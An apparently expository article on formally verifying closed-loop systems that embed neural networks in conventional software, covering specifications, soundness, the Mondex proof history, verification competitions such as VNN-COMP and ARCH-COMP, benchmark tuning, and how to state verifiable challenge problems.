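# Formal verification of systems that combine machine learning with conventional software

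## What these systems are and why they are hard to verify

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers have long applied it to circuits, device drivers and compilers. A newer branch deals with systems in which a neural network trained on data is embedded in hand-written code, and the two together control a physical system such as an aircraft, a car, a drug pump or a factory machine. Applications range from cooling towers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, to systems that advise pilots, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

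The *ML component* is the part whose behaviour comes from training, usually a neural network. *Conventional software* is the hand-written code around it. The *plant* is the physical process that the system controls, which engineers describe with equations.

### The loop from sensor to plant and back

Most of these systems have the same structure. A sensor measures the plant and produces numbers, such as a distance, a speed or the pixels of an image. The network turns these into an estimate (an obstacle 40 metres ahead) or a proposed action (brake). Decision code applies hand-written rules to the network's output to produce a command, which a low-level controller converts into brake pressure or motor current. The plant responds, the sensor measures its new state, and the cycle repeats. This feedback makes the system a *closed loop* and complicates verification, because an error in the network's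 output changes the state of the plant and therefore the network's next input.

Daggitt and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand, in which a car must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The car's sensor measures its distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 units, and the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step. At each step, the software passes the current and previous sensor readings to a neural network, which returns a change in sideways velocity. The software then adds this change to the current velocity. Daggitt and colleagues write such a system as W(S(N)), where the network N is inside conventional software S, which is inside a model W of the physical world.

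### What a proof establishes

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The property, stated mathematically, is called the *specification*. The procedure outputs yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run that violates the specification.

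For a network on its own, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form. The specification consists of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. If f is the function that the network computes, the question is whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every possible input x. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P and whose output violates Q. For the car in the crosswind, P confines the newest reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁ to the range from −3.25 to 3.25. Q relates the output to those readings:

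|f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

The network's output must therefore stay within 1.25 of −2x₀ + x₁. The proof that the car stays on the road requires nothing else of the network.

A verification method is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Testing can find counterexamples, but passing every test does not prove that the property holds for untested inputs.

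Most verification methods assume a ReLU network, which consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Training sets the weights and constants.

A toy network shows why soundness is easier to get than completeness. It takes one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs the sum of two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The sum equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A quick method might track only the range of each unit. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2. This interval is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every true output but also values that never occur. The method can use it to soundly prove that the output stays below 2.5. It cannot prove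 that the output stays below 1.5, so it raises a false alarm even though that claim is also true. Tracking the ranges separately loses the fact that the two units are never positive at the same time.

Complete methods avoid the false alarm by treating the zero and non-zero cases of each unit separately. But the number of cases can double with every unit, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all instances. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) divides the field into constraint-based (complete) and abstraction-based (approximate) techniques. Many current tools combine calculating bounds with searching over cases.

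### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a system "verified" may mean that the network satisfies a property, that the whole system is safe, or that the program on the machine is the one the proof describes. The car example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

A network that computes exactly −2x₀ + x₁ satisfies the property above with the full margin to spare. Suppose the car starts at rest on the centre line, the sensor is perfect, and the wind rises to 1 and stays there. After one step the car is 1 unit off centre. The network returns −2, and the car is back at the centre a step later and remains there. If a programmer passes the two readings in the wrong order, the same network still satisfies its property. But after the first step it returns +1 instead of −2, and the car's positions over three steps are 1, 3 and 6. A correct system would never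 produce a reading beyond 3.25. The fault is entirely in the conventional software, so no analysis of the network could find it.

Next suppose the programmer fixes the order and someone proves the whole loop safe. The proof covers a mathematical model with a particular set of weights. If the build script packs the weights from an earlier training run, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the car. Subtler mismatches have the same effect. Verification tools commonly analyse a copy of the network in an exchange format, and Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between that copy and the running code the "implementation gap". Even with the right weights, floating-point rounding can make the deployed network compute a different function from the one in the proof, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

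Even if a program exactly matches the design used in the proof, the system is unsafe if that design is unsafe. A proof of system safety also holds only under its assumptions. If the theorem assumes smaller changes in the wind, a gust that shifts it by 3 units in one step may push the car off the road without contradicting the theorem.

Much of the published work addresses the network alone. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, list verifying models instead of systems among the field's main problems. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system with a neural component, points out that tools for checking a network in isolation cannot establish that a closed loop stays safe over time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that component proofs are useful only if somebody also justifies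 the assumptions behind them, the transformations that data undergo as they pass between components, and the interfaces themselves, which is where the car with the swapped readings failed.

### Why proofs about ordinary programs do not carry over

To prove something about an ordinary program, an engineer usually needs *invariants*, conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. Anyone who understands the loop can read that condition off the code. Finding invariants and writing out the proofs has always been the hard part of the work, but it is becoming much easier. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how a language model proposes proofs and annotations and a conventional checker accepts or rejects them. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic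 Software Verification* (2026) tests Claude Code, a general coding tool, on writing complete proofs of whole lemmas for the proof assistant Coq. Claude Code did better than earlier systems built specifically for this task.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone must still decide what to prove. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of 500 real software issues with formal specifications, shows how much this matters even for ordinary code. A quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed the usual tests had counterexamples. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85% to 95%. When the model wrote its own specification, the usual failure was to specify only part of the required behaviour.

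For many ML components, nobody has a correct specification. People can recognize a pedestrian, for example, but have no written definition of one in terms of pixel values, so engineers train a network for the task instead of writing a program. The National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a set of training examples then replaces the written functional specification that each component has in traditional design. No data set can contain every combination of camera image and lidar scan, so this kind of specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the hope that the network behaves reasonably between the examples.

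In the crosswind example, the world model and the software contain distance and velocity as named quantities that a proof can use, but the network contains only weights. Daggitt and colleagues conclude that a network has no semantically meaningful decomposition, which rules out the standard strategy of proving small parts and combining the proofs. *Vehicle* (2024), which presents a specification language for such systems, reports that the largest network then verified purely inside an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers handled networks with up to millions. *Vehicle* also notes that conventional software is usually more or less correct by the time someone tries to verify it, but a network that has learned from data alone often lacks the desired property. The attempt to verify it then produces a counterexample, and the network goes through another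 round of training.

Size makes both problems worse. The car's network has two inputs, but a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million, each with 256 possible values, and the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Ordinary programs can have enormous input spaces too, but their branches often sort the inputs into a manageable number of cases, and a proof can cover all the inputs in each case at once. In a ReLU network every unit is a branch, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of branches, and nothing in the weights indicates which of them matter.

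### The five challenges of Verified AI

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry set out most of these difficulties in 2016, when few tools for the problem existed. They defined "Verified AI" as the goal of building AI-based systems that provably meet mathematical requirements, and listed five challenges:

- Modelling the environment. For a device driver the boundary between system and surroundings is clear. For a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A model that allows every conceivable behaviour of other drivers is no remedy, because it produces too many spurious bug reports to be useful.
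- Writing the specification, for instance for a module that distinguishes people from other objects.
- Modelling a system that learns. A network with millions of training examples behind it is hard to model even after training stops, and some systems go on changing in use.
- Generating training and test data systematically, given that tiny changes to an input can make a classifier fail.
- Scaling up the verification engines, which must handle continuous physics, discrete logic, probabilities and quantitative requirements together.

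Later versions of the list include design methods that make a system correct by construction, and they cover data under the other challenges.

They proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the network. Nobody can define a pedestrian, but it is easy to require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object, without mentioning the network. For the learned component itself, they thought that an approximate specification, inferred from observed behaviour, could suffice for testing. A proof that treats the network and the rest of the system separately needs a more precise one. In the crosswind example, the safety of the car depends on an exact bound of 1.25. End-to-end specification therefore postpones the need to specify the component but does not remove it. The component's specification can be written when the input is two sensor readings, but when the input is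 an image, somebody still has to define which images it covers.

Nine years later the National Academies were more pessimistic. Their report found that formal methods can certify robustness only against narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large, deep networks, so engineers depend on testing. It also found that some assumptions behind a learned component, such as whether its training data vary in all the ways that matter, cannot be checked before deployment. Even the detector that decides whether a vehicle is within its operating conditions may rely on error-prone machine learning. The report concluded that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical foundations discount rare events. This conclusion is hard to dispute for computer vision, where most of the evidence comes from, but it fits small controllers less well. Daggitt and colleagues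 have since proved that a model of a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a June 2024 workshop of 30 specialists. Like Seshia and colleagues, they treat modelling open, partly observable environments as central to the verification problem. They acknowledge progress on networks in isolation but regard extending it to guarantees about whole systems as unsolved. They also stress the "reality gap", meaning the noise, hardware limits and unforeseen interactions that no design-time model contains. Their roadmap puts certified autonomy that combines learned and symbolic parts more than 20 years away. The medical device proof does not refute that estimate, because it concerns a model with known equations. A certifier would also want evidence that the equations describe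 the patient and that the device runs the same network as the one in the proof.

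## How shared challenge problems have directed verification research

A challenge problem is a published system and specification that many groups try to verify, each with its own method, so that researchers can compare the results. The practice developed in the 2000s, when computer scientists wanted to extend program verification beyond small examples. It has since spread to neural networks and to the closed-loop systems that contain them.

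### The verifying compiler and the pilot projects

In 2002 Tony Hoare, who had devised one of the first logics for proving programs correct, chaired a committee that asked British researchers for long-term "grand challenges" in computing. Woodcock (2019) recounts in *Verification Challenges* that the committee received 109 submissions, from which seven themes emerged. Hoare's own challenge was to build a verifying compiler, which would check a program against its specification as routinely as an ordinary compiler checks for type errors.

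In *Verified software*, Hoare and Misra (2005) proposed an international project to build a repository of a million lines of machine-checked code within about twenty years, using more than a thousand person-years of work. They expected more than half of the effort to go into verifying actual programs and only a small share into theory. The repository would also hold challenge problems that the research community considered ready for verification, at first mostly programs that someone had already verified, often by hand. Hoare and Misra also wanted competitions, and suggested requiring tools to produce proofs and counterexamples that independent tools could check.

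Woodcock lists seven pilot projects, all tied to organisations with real products. They include a file store from NASA, a cardiac pacemaker from Boston Scientific, and Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine. The Hyper-V target was 100,000 lines of concurrent C and 5,000 lines of assembly code, which Microsoft had written for speed rather than ease of proof. Engineers annotated the C code with the conditions it should satisfy. A tool called VCC turned the code and annotations into logical formulas, and a solver called Z3 tried to prove them. Z3 became far more widely useful than the project. Woodcock counts 5,000 citations in eleven years and applications from cryptographic libraries to real-time scheduling.

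It is hard to say how much the programme achieved overall. Woodcock's review gives no count of verified lines of code, the measure Hoare and Misra had chosen. It names about fifty organisations using formal methods in 2019, compared with nine for 2002, but faster computers and better solvers might have produced much of that growth without the programme. Mondex is better evidence, because researchers worked on the same problem before and after.

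### Mondex

Mondex is electronic cash on a smart card. Two cards pass money between them without contacting a bank, so anyone who broke the protocol could effectively counterfeit money. The card of the early 1990s had an 8-bit processor and 256 bytes of working memory, and its owner could cut the power in the middle of a payment by pulling it out of the reader. The developers, then part of the National Westminster Bank, aimed for Level E6, the highest level of the security standard ITSEC. It required formal models of the security policy and the design, and a proof that the design satisfies the policy.

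*The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* (Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues, 2008) describes the work from the specifiers' and evaluators' perspectives. The software house Logica wrote two models in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. The policy model, about 20 pages long, treats a payment as a single step. Its main requirements are that no payment creates money and that no money disappears without a record. The design model, about 60 pages long, specifies the messages that the cards exchange. The team then had to prove *refinement*, meaning that the policy model allows everything the design model can do.

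The textbook proof rules for Z were too weak for this because they work forwards in time, matching each step of the design to a step of the policy. In the policy model a payment succeeds or fails at once, but in the real protocol the outcome stays open for several messages, so the forward match fails. Theorists knew of "backwards" rules that could handle such cases, but some academics had dismissed them as unimportant in practice. The team derived a version for Z in an 80-page document and then wrote more than 200 pages of proof by hand. The work exposed a flaw in one of the minor protocols, and the developers changed the design. Mondex received its certificate in the late 1990s and was the first product to reach that level.

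The proof was done by hand and was not checked by machine. The Verified Software Repository's *GC6* page quotes an email from the time describing cost-effective mechanisation of such a large proof as "beyond the state of the art". The evaluators accepted a hand proof for much the same reason, though they expected that later projects might need a machine-checked one.

In January 2006 seven teams agreed to spend a year, without funding, finding out how much of the proof they could now automate. An eighth group, in Augsburg, had started separately. The best-documented results are these:

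| Group and tool | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Southampton, Event-B | about 2 weeks | New models at ten levels of detail; 703 proof obligations, over 97% proved automatically |
| Augsburg, KIV | 1 person-month | One refinement proof in place of the original two; a small problem in the underlying theory |
| York, Z/Eves | about 8 weeks | Original models almost unchanged; four missing properties and an undocumented assumption |
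| MIT, Alloy | not given | Automatic check with up to eight objects of each kind; three bugs, including a wrong case analysis in a proof |

The York result is the hardest to reconcile with the 1996 experts' view that mechanising the proof was "beyond the state of the art". Z/Eves already existed when Logica did the original work, so the team could have mechanised the proof then, with an estimated 10% more effort. That figure is probably too low. The York team started from a finished and carefully structured hand proof, and Woodcock, one of its two members, had worked on the original. The published version also leaves out much of the real card's functionality. Even so, the estimate is low enough to undermine the experts' view, and nobody would have found this out if the specification had stayed private.

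The groups disagreed about how far they could change the problem. The "Archaeologists" left the original documents as they were, because a proof about a modified model might not apply to Mondex. The "Technologists" translated or rebuilt the models to suit newer tools. Southampton built new models and got the most automation, but York, which stayed close to the old ones, found more errors in them. In *Verification of Mondex Electronic Purses with KIV*, Grandy, Bischof and colleagues later extended the Augsburg proofs to running source code for a smart card, which the original challenge had not asked for.

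### Competitions for networks and closed loops

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is the main competition for verifying neural networks on their own, and has run every year since 2020. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, entered two tools in the first edition and reports that the organisers did not rank the entries. The organisers aimed to standardise and share benchmarks. The competition now ranks tools under fairly elaborate rules.

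An *instance* consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a *benchmark* is a set of related instances. Tool teams and outside researchers propose benchmarks, and the teams vote on them. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. All networks use the ONNX format, and all specifications use the VNN-LIB format. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between machines geared towards ordinary processors or graphics processors. Teams fix their tools' settings before the final test sets become public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Proposers therefore supply a program that generates new instances from a random seed, according to the VNN-COMP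 website.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it gives up or runs out of time. Each benchmark counts equally, whatever its size. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so if one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers check the counterexample by running it through the network.

Rounding errors complicate even this check. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specification's limits by a tiny margin, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could in principle both count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a counterexample overrules another tool's proof only if it meets the specification exactly. If the input is valid and the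 output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool that produced the counterexample keeps its points, but the other tool's proof stands.

For closed loops, the nearest equivalent is the artificial intelligence and neural network control systems (AINNCS) category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition on systems that mix software and physics. Each problem combines a trained controller with equations for the system it controls, a set of starting states and a requirement on the system's behavior over time. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues stress in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that they only want to show what current tools can do, not rank them. Participants choose the problems on an open web forum. Holzinger and Ladner explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026) that teams submit each tool in a container, a package with all the software it needs, so that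 a server can run every entry on the same hardware and archive the results. The problems are fully public and teams see their results immediately, so they can adjust their settings to each problem.

The ABZ conference brings together users of specification notations such as Alloy, B and Z, and its challenge problems cover whole designs. The organisers publish a requirements document for one realistic system, and participants write papers about their models and proofs, which are not scored. Past systems include an aircraft landing gear in 2014, a haemodialysis machine in 2016 and a lung ventilator in 2024. The 2025 problem included a learned component, a trained agent that made the driving decisions for a car on a motorway, and participants had to design a safety controller for the car.

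Recent participation in the two tool competitions looks like this:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP teams | 8 (one withdrew) | 11, with 13 tools |
| VNN-COMP benchmarks | 16 regular, 9 extended | 24 regular, 6 extended |
| AINNCS tools | 5 | 4 |
| AINNCS benchmarks | 12 | the same 12 |

VNN-COMP's regular track grew mainly because more participants voted to include existing benchmarks. Of its 24 benchmarks in 2026, 23 had appeared somewhere in the 2025 edition, though a few were revised. Meanwhile, the closed-loop category, which comes closer to assessing the safety of an actual system, lost a tool and added no new problems.

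### What the competitions have produced

Researchers can use shared challenge problems to measure progress on a fixed problem, much as they did with the Mondex electronic purse. When researchers first verified the networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, single instances took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance. Some of that gain comes from faster hardware.

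The competitions have also forced people to agree on formats, and a format's limits affect which problems they can pose. The first version of the VNN-LIB format had no trigonometric functions, so a benchmark on power grids encodes the physical constraints in the network itself. Version 2.0, which came into use in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification. Four new benchmarks in the extended track exist only in that version.

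Running many tools on the same instances also exposes bugs in the tools. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The worst case was caused by a last-minute error in the code that wrote out the counterexamples. Comparing tools cannot catch a false proof if no other tool finds the counterexample, so two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and the other contains counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies the idea to networks written as ordinary C code, with 912 programs whose correct verdicts are known.

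A better remedy, which Hoare and Misra proposed in 2005, is to require tools to produce evidence that another program can check. The competition for conventional software already does some of this. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), the report on its 15th edition, covers both verifiers and validators, which check the evidence that verifiers give for their answers. VNN-COMP checks counterexamples but still accepts a tool's report that a property holds without checking a proof. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal.

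### Tuned tools and convenient problems

The most common objection to these competitions is that teams tune their tools to the benchmarks, so a high score may not carry over to new problems. There is good evidence of tuning in VNN-COMP. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, maintain a separate competition version and ask people to use the main version for anything else. The NNV team chooses its solving strategy benchmark by benchmark. Random seeds prevent teams from tuning to individual instances, but teams still know the kind of network and property in advance. The schedule in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) left more than seven weeks between the deadline for new benchmarks and the deadline for final tool scripts, and most benchmarks were at least a year old.

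Tuning doesn't fully explain the rankings, however. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that two people at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Years of public benchmarks and automatic scoring probably helped, since a coding agent can test each change against them. They also make it easy to fit a tool to those benchmarks, so entries like this one strengthen the case for using problems that nobody has seen before.

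Under the voting rule, the teams that enter tools also decide which benchmarks go into the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. For three image benchmarks, it removed the instances that a basic version of its own method could already verify. This makes the benchmarks harder, which is useful, but it also defines "hard" in terms of one family of methods. Six of the nine signatories of the 2026 report also belong to teams that entered tools. Such overlap is difficult to avoid in a small field, and the organisers publish the benchmarks, results and evaluation platform so that others can check them.

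Critics also complain that the networks are small, which is only partly true of VNN-COMP. Its largest network has 138 million parameters, but proposers often simplify networks until tools can handle them. For the benchmark on vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, they cut the number of layers to two or three, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of test images correctly. For an object detector, they replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. A database application originally used several networks in a tree, with conventional software choosing which one to run next. Few tools could handle this switching, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead, and the benchmark no longer covered a system that combined networks with conventional software.

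The Archaeologists of Mondex would have found even more to object to in the closed-loop category, where two teams changed the problems they verified. One tool, immrax, cannot model a controller that updates its command at fixed intervals, so its developers treat every controller as if it reacted continuously. The developers of CORA verified the problem of balancing a pole on a cart only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting quantities to 40% of its original size, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original set of starting states by volume. Both teams disclose these changes, but a reader who looks only at the tick in the results table could easily miss them.

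The organisers accept much of this criticism. Sasaki and colleagues write that agreeing on benchmarks took compromises and that the selection may favour some tools. They don't rank the tools, which is sensible partly because of this possible bias. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future editions include less tuning, stricter soundness checks and dedicated benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year.

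Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple in 2026, partly to find out which benchmarks had become too easy. It searches for a counterexample, tries two standard ways of bounding the output, and then stops. On one set of image classifiers it solved 82% of the instances, against 84% for the best tools, so that benchmark is now a poor measure of the state of the art. On a harder set, CIFAR-100, it solved 17% and the best tool solved 80%, which is much better evidence that the advanced methods add something.

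Woodcock's 2019 review ends by calling for the verification of autonomous vehicles to be the next grand challenge, and links it to the computer scientist Butler Lampson's 2002 goal of ending road deaths. Woodcock argued that the major problem for verification was now systems that combine software with physical processes, because their descriptions mix discrete and continuous behaviour, hardware and environment. The existing competitions cover small parts of such a vehicle. In the AINNCS problem on cruise control, a network with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. The network receives the distance and speeds as numbers, so the problem leaves out the camera and anything else needed to measure them.

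## How to state a challenge so that a solution can be judged

If a challenge is well stated, two people working independently can agree on whether a submitted proof solves it. Published challenges often omit something they need for this, and nobody notices until two teams report conflicting results. Whoever writes a challenge has eight points to settle. An assessor can use the same list on a finished proof, because the team must have decided every point that the challenge left open.

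| What to settle | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The system boundary, including all conventional software between the sensor, the network and the plant | Teams verify different systems under the same name |
| The plant equations, their units and the timing of the controller | A proof for one timing may be false for another |
| The initial states and operating conditions | The property fails at the start, or teams shrink the starting set until a proof succeeds |
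| The property, its time horizon and the environment choices it covers | "Safe" may mean safe for five seconds among considerate drivers |
| A usefulness requirement | A controller that does nothing passes |
| Agreement between the text and the supplied files | Teams that follow the text and teams that run the files solve different problems |
| Rules for accepting a proof or a counterexample | Rounding or simulation error decides the result |
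| Instances of graded difficulty | All tools succeed or all fail, and the results reveal nothing about progress |

### Boundary and timing

A network's output rarely reaches the plant unchanged. In TORA, one of the closed-loop competition problems, a rotating weight must steady a cart on a spring. One of the three controllers subtracts 10 from the network's output, and the other two multiply it by 11. Sasaki and colleagues give these conversions in the problem description, but a team that loads only the network file will verify a different system. It is safer to build the conversions into the network file as extra layers, as the proposers of a spacecraft-docking problem did.

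If the surrounding software does more than simple arithmetic, the challenge should include its code. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and Gerasimou, 2025) shows that it is practical to verify driving controllers directly at code level instead of through a model.

Timing is easier to overlook. A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between. In the competition's single-pendulum problem, the network chooses a torque T every 0.05 seconds. With the published values for mass, length and gravity, the angle θ from the upright position obeys

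θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T

The pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. Its angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second. Three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved this. With immrax, which treats every controller as continuous, the result changed from verified to violated. A run from the largest starting angle and velocity, 1.175 and 0.2, is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds.

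Both results can be correct because they concern different systems. Engineers know that slow sampling can ruin a controller that works well in continuous time. The pendulum shows that a controller that fails in continuous time can also work when sampled slowly. A proof under one reading therefore does not establish the same result under the other, so immrax's proofs for cruise control and other problems do not confirm the other tools' results. The competition also defines a discrete-time version of each problem, which moves the state forward in straight-line steps, so one problem name can refer to three systems.

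### Starting states, deadlines and the environment

The starting states must satisfy any property that applies from the beginning. The docking problem limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002054 metres per second for each metre of distance from the target. At the closest and fastest starting point, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. The problem is therefore consistent, but by a small margin, and an author should do this arithmetic before publishing.

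A challenge also needs to state the operating conditions, because without them a requirement may be impossible to meet. For example, a car cannot avoid all collisions if it may start too close to the one in front to stop. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), a response to the ABZ motorway challenge, therefore excludes starting states from which no controller could prevent a crash.

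Deadlines need the same care. The competition's quadrotor starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4. It must reach the range from 0.94 to 1.06 and "remain within these bounds", with a time horizon of five seconds, but the description gives no deadline for entering the range. One team could prove that the altitude is in range at five seconds, another that it stays in range from the third second onwards, and both could claim success. The navigation problem in the same collection is clearer because it requires a robot to avoid an obstacle for the whole six seconds and be inside the goal region at exactly six seconds.

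A property also needs to specify what the environment may do. For one initial rate of descent in the aircraft problem VerticalCAS, CORA proves safety if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations and finds a violation if the pilot always picks the worst. The unicycle problem includes a small disturbance with known limits, but the description doesn't specify whether it can vary over time. JuliaReach treats it as constant but unknown. This choice hardly matters for such a small disturbance, but it could change the result for a vehicle in gusty wind.

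In the motorway challenge, a claim that a network is safe means very little unless it specifies how the other drivers behave. Prebet and colleagues trained a network in the supplied simulator and found no crashes in 1,000 simulated trips. They then made the car in front brake hard and limited their own car to the weakest braking that the written specification allows. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 trips, although timely braking would have prevented every crash. The simulator controls the other cars with a model from research on traffic congestion, in which cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn from such cases.

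### Controllers that do nothing

The cruise-control problem lacks a usefulness requirement. The car is supposed to travel at 30 metres per second and keep its distance when the car in front slows down, but the property requires only that the gap be at least 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds.

Suppose the network always outputs zero, so that the rear car neither accelerates nor brakes. In the worst permitted start, the gap is 79 metres, the front car travels at 32 metres per second and the rear car at 30.2. Over the next five seconds, the front car covers about 139 metres while slowing down, and the rear car covers about 151. The final gap is more than 67 metres and the property requires only about 52, so the network passes.

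The docking problem does not test docking either. The spacecraft starts between 99 and 150 metres from its target and must obey the speed limit for 40 seconds. At those distances the limit is at most about half a metre per second, so a spacecraft that obeys it cannot travel much more than 20 metres. A controller could satisfy the property by stopping the spacecraft and leaving it there.

A safety measure can unintentionally make a car barely move, and counting only crashes would not reveal this. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues added an enforcer to the agents supplied with the motorway challenge. An enforcer is code that replaces the network's choice when a rule requires it. Their strictest version brakes whenever the gap to the car in front is smaller than a worst-case safety distance. With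 the ordinary single-lane agent, it had no crashes in 50 runs of 100 simulated seconds, but the car covered only 0.08 kilometres on average. Without the enforcer, the same agent covered 0.97 kilometres, also without a crash. With a version that also accelerated when the car in front was far away, it covered 1.44 kilometres and still had no crashes.

This is partly because the agent slows to a halt when it detects no car ahead. The strict enforcer brings about that situation sooner, after which it doesn't need to intervene.

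Usefulness requirements are often harder to prove than safety requirements because progress depends on the environment. For example, no controller can make a car advance through a stationary queue. A conditional requirement avoids this problem, such as one that the car reach 25 metres per second within 20 seconds whenever the road is clear for 200 metres.

### When the text and the files disagree

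In the competition's attitude-control problem, a neural network controls the rotation of a rigid body. The body must not enter an unsafe set of orientations and rotation speeds for three seconds. The description ends with "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Taken literally, this means the task is to find a run that enters the unsafe set. But CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that no such run exists.

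The sentence is probably a slip, but a newcomer cannot tell whether the three proofs solve the problem or show that it has no solution. In the entry for immrax, the results table marks the problem as violated, but according to the accompanying text, the team verified it. The report's closing discussion lists attitude control among the problems where the continuous reading can change the outcome, which fits the table. The text is more likely to be right, because the entry presents a calculation of the system's reachable states and no violating run.

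In the ABZ 2025 challenge, the written specification did not match the software. According to the specification, the network chooses an action such as braking or accelerating, and the car's speed changes accordingly. In the supplied configuration, each action raises or lowers a reference speed in steps of 5, and a low-level controller adjusts the actual speed towards the reference. If the car is travelling at 10 and the reference is 20, the action "brake" lowers the reference to 15, and the car accelerates. Prebet and colleagues point out that "faster" can similarly slow the car down if the reference is below the current speed.

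A proof based on the written actions therefore doesn't apply to the supplied agents. Prebet and colleagues changed the simulator's configuration to match the text and trained new networks. Bombarda and colleagues kept the supplied agents and proved that their enforcer outputs the command "slower" whenever the gap is too small. Their proof covers only the command. If the command acts through the reference speed, as seems likely, the car may not slow down immediately. Their tests give some reassurance on this point, with one crash in 800 runs with an enforcer compared with 210 in 400 runs without one.

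Bombarda and colleagues also had to work out several assumptions by reading the code and experimenting. For instance, positions refer to the centre of each vehicle, so the gap between two cars is one vehicle length shorter than the difference between their positions. The agent sees only the four nearest vehicles in front, up to 200 metres away, which may be less than the safe stopping distance. They traced the single crash to this limited view combined with a slow reaction time.

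Prebet and colleagues treated the text as correct and the simulator as wrong, but acknowledged that this is not always right. If the simulator reproduces a real vehicle's software, the text should be corrected instead. An author can prevent most of these disputes by stating which version takes precedence and publishing a few short runs in full, with the state, the network's output, the final command and the next state at every step. One published run from the upper corner of the pendulum's starting set would have exposed the difference in timing.

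### What counts as a proof or a counterexample

A simulated crash may be caused by an error in the simulation. Prebet and colleagues found 221 simulated cases in which the car crashed even though it braked as hard as it could. Their safety proof had ruled out such crashes. The crashes they examined disappeared when they simulated the motion in finer steps.

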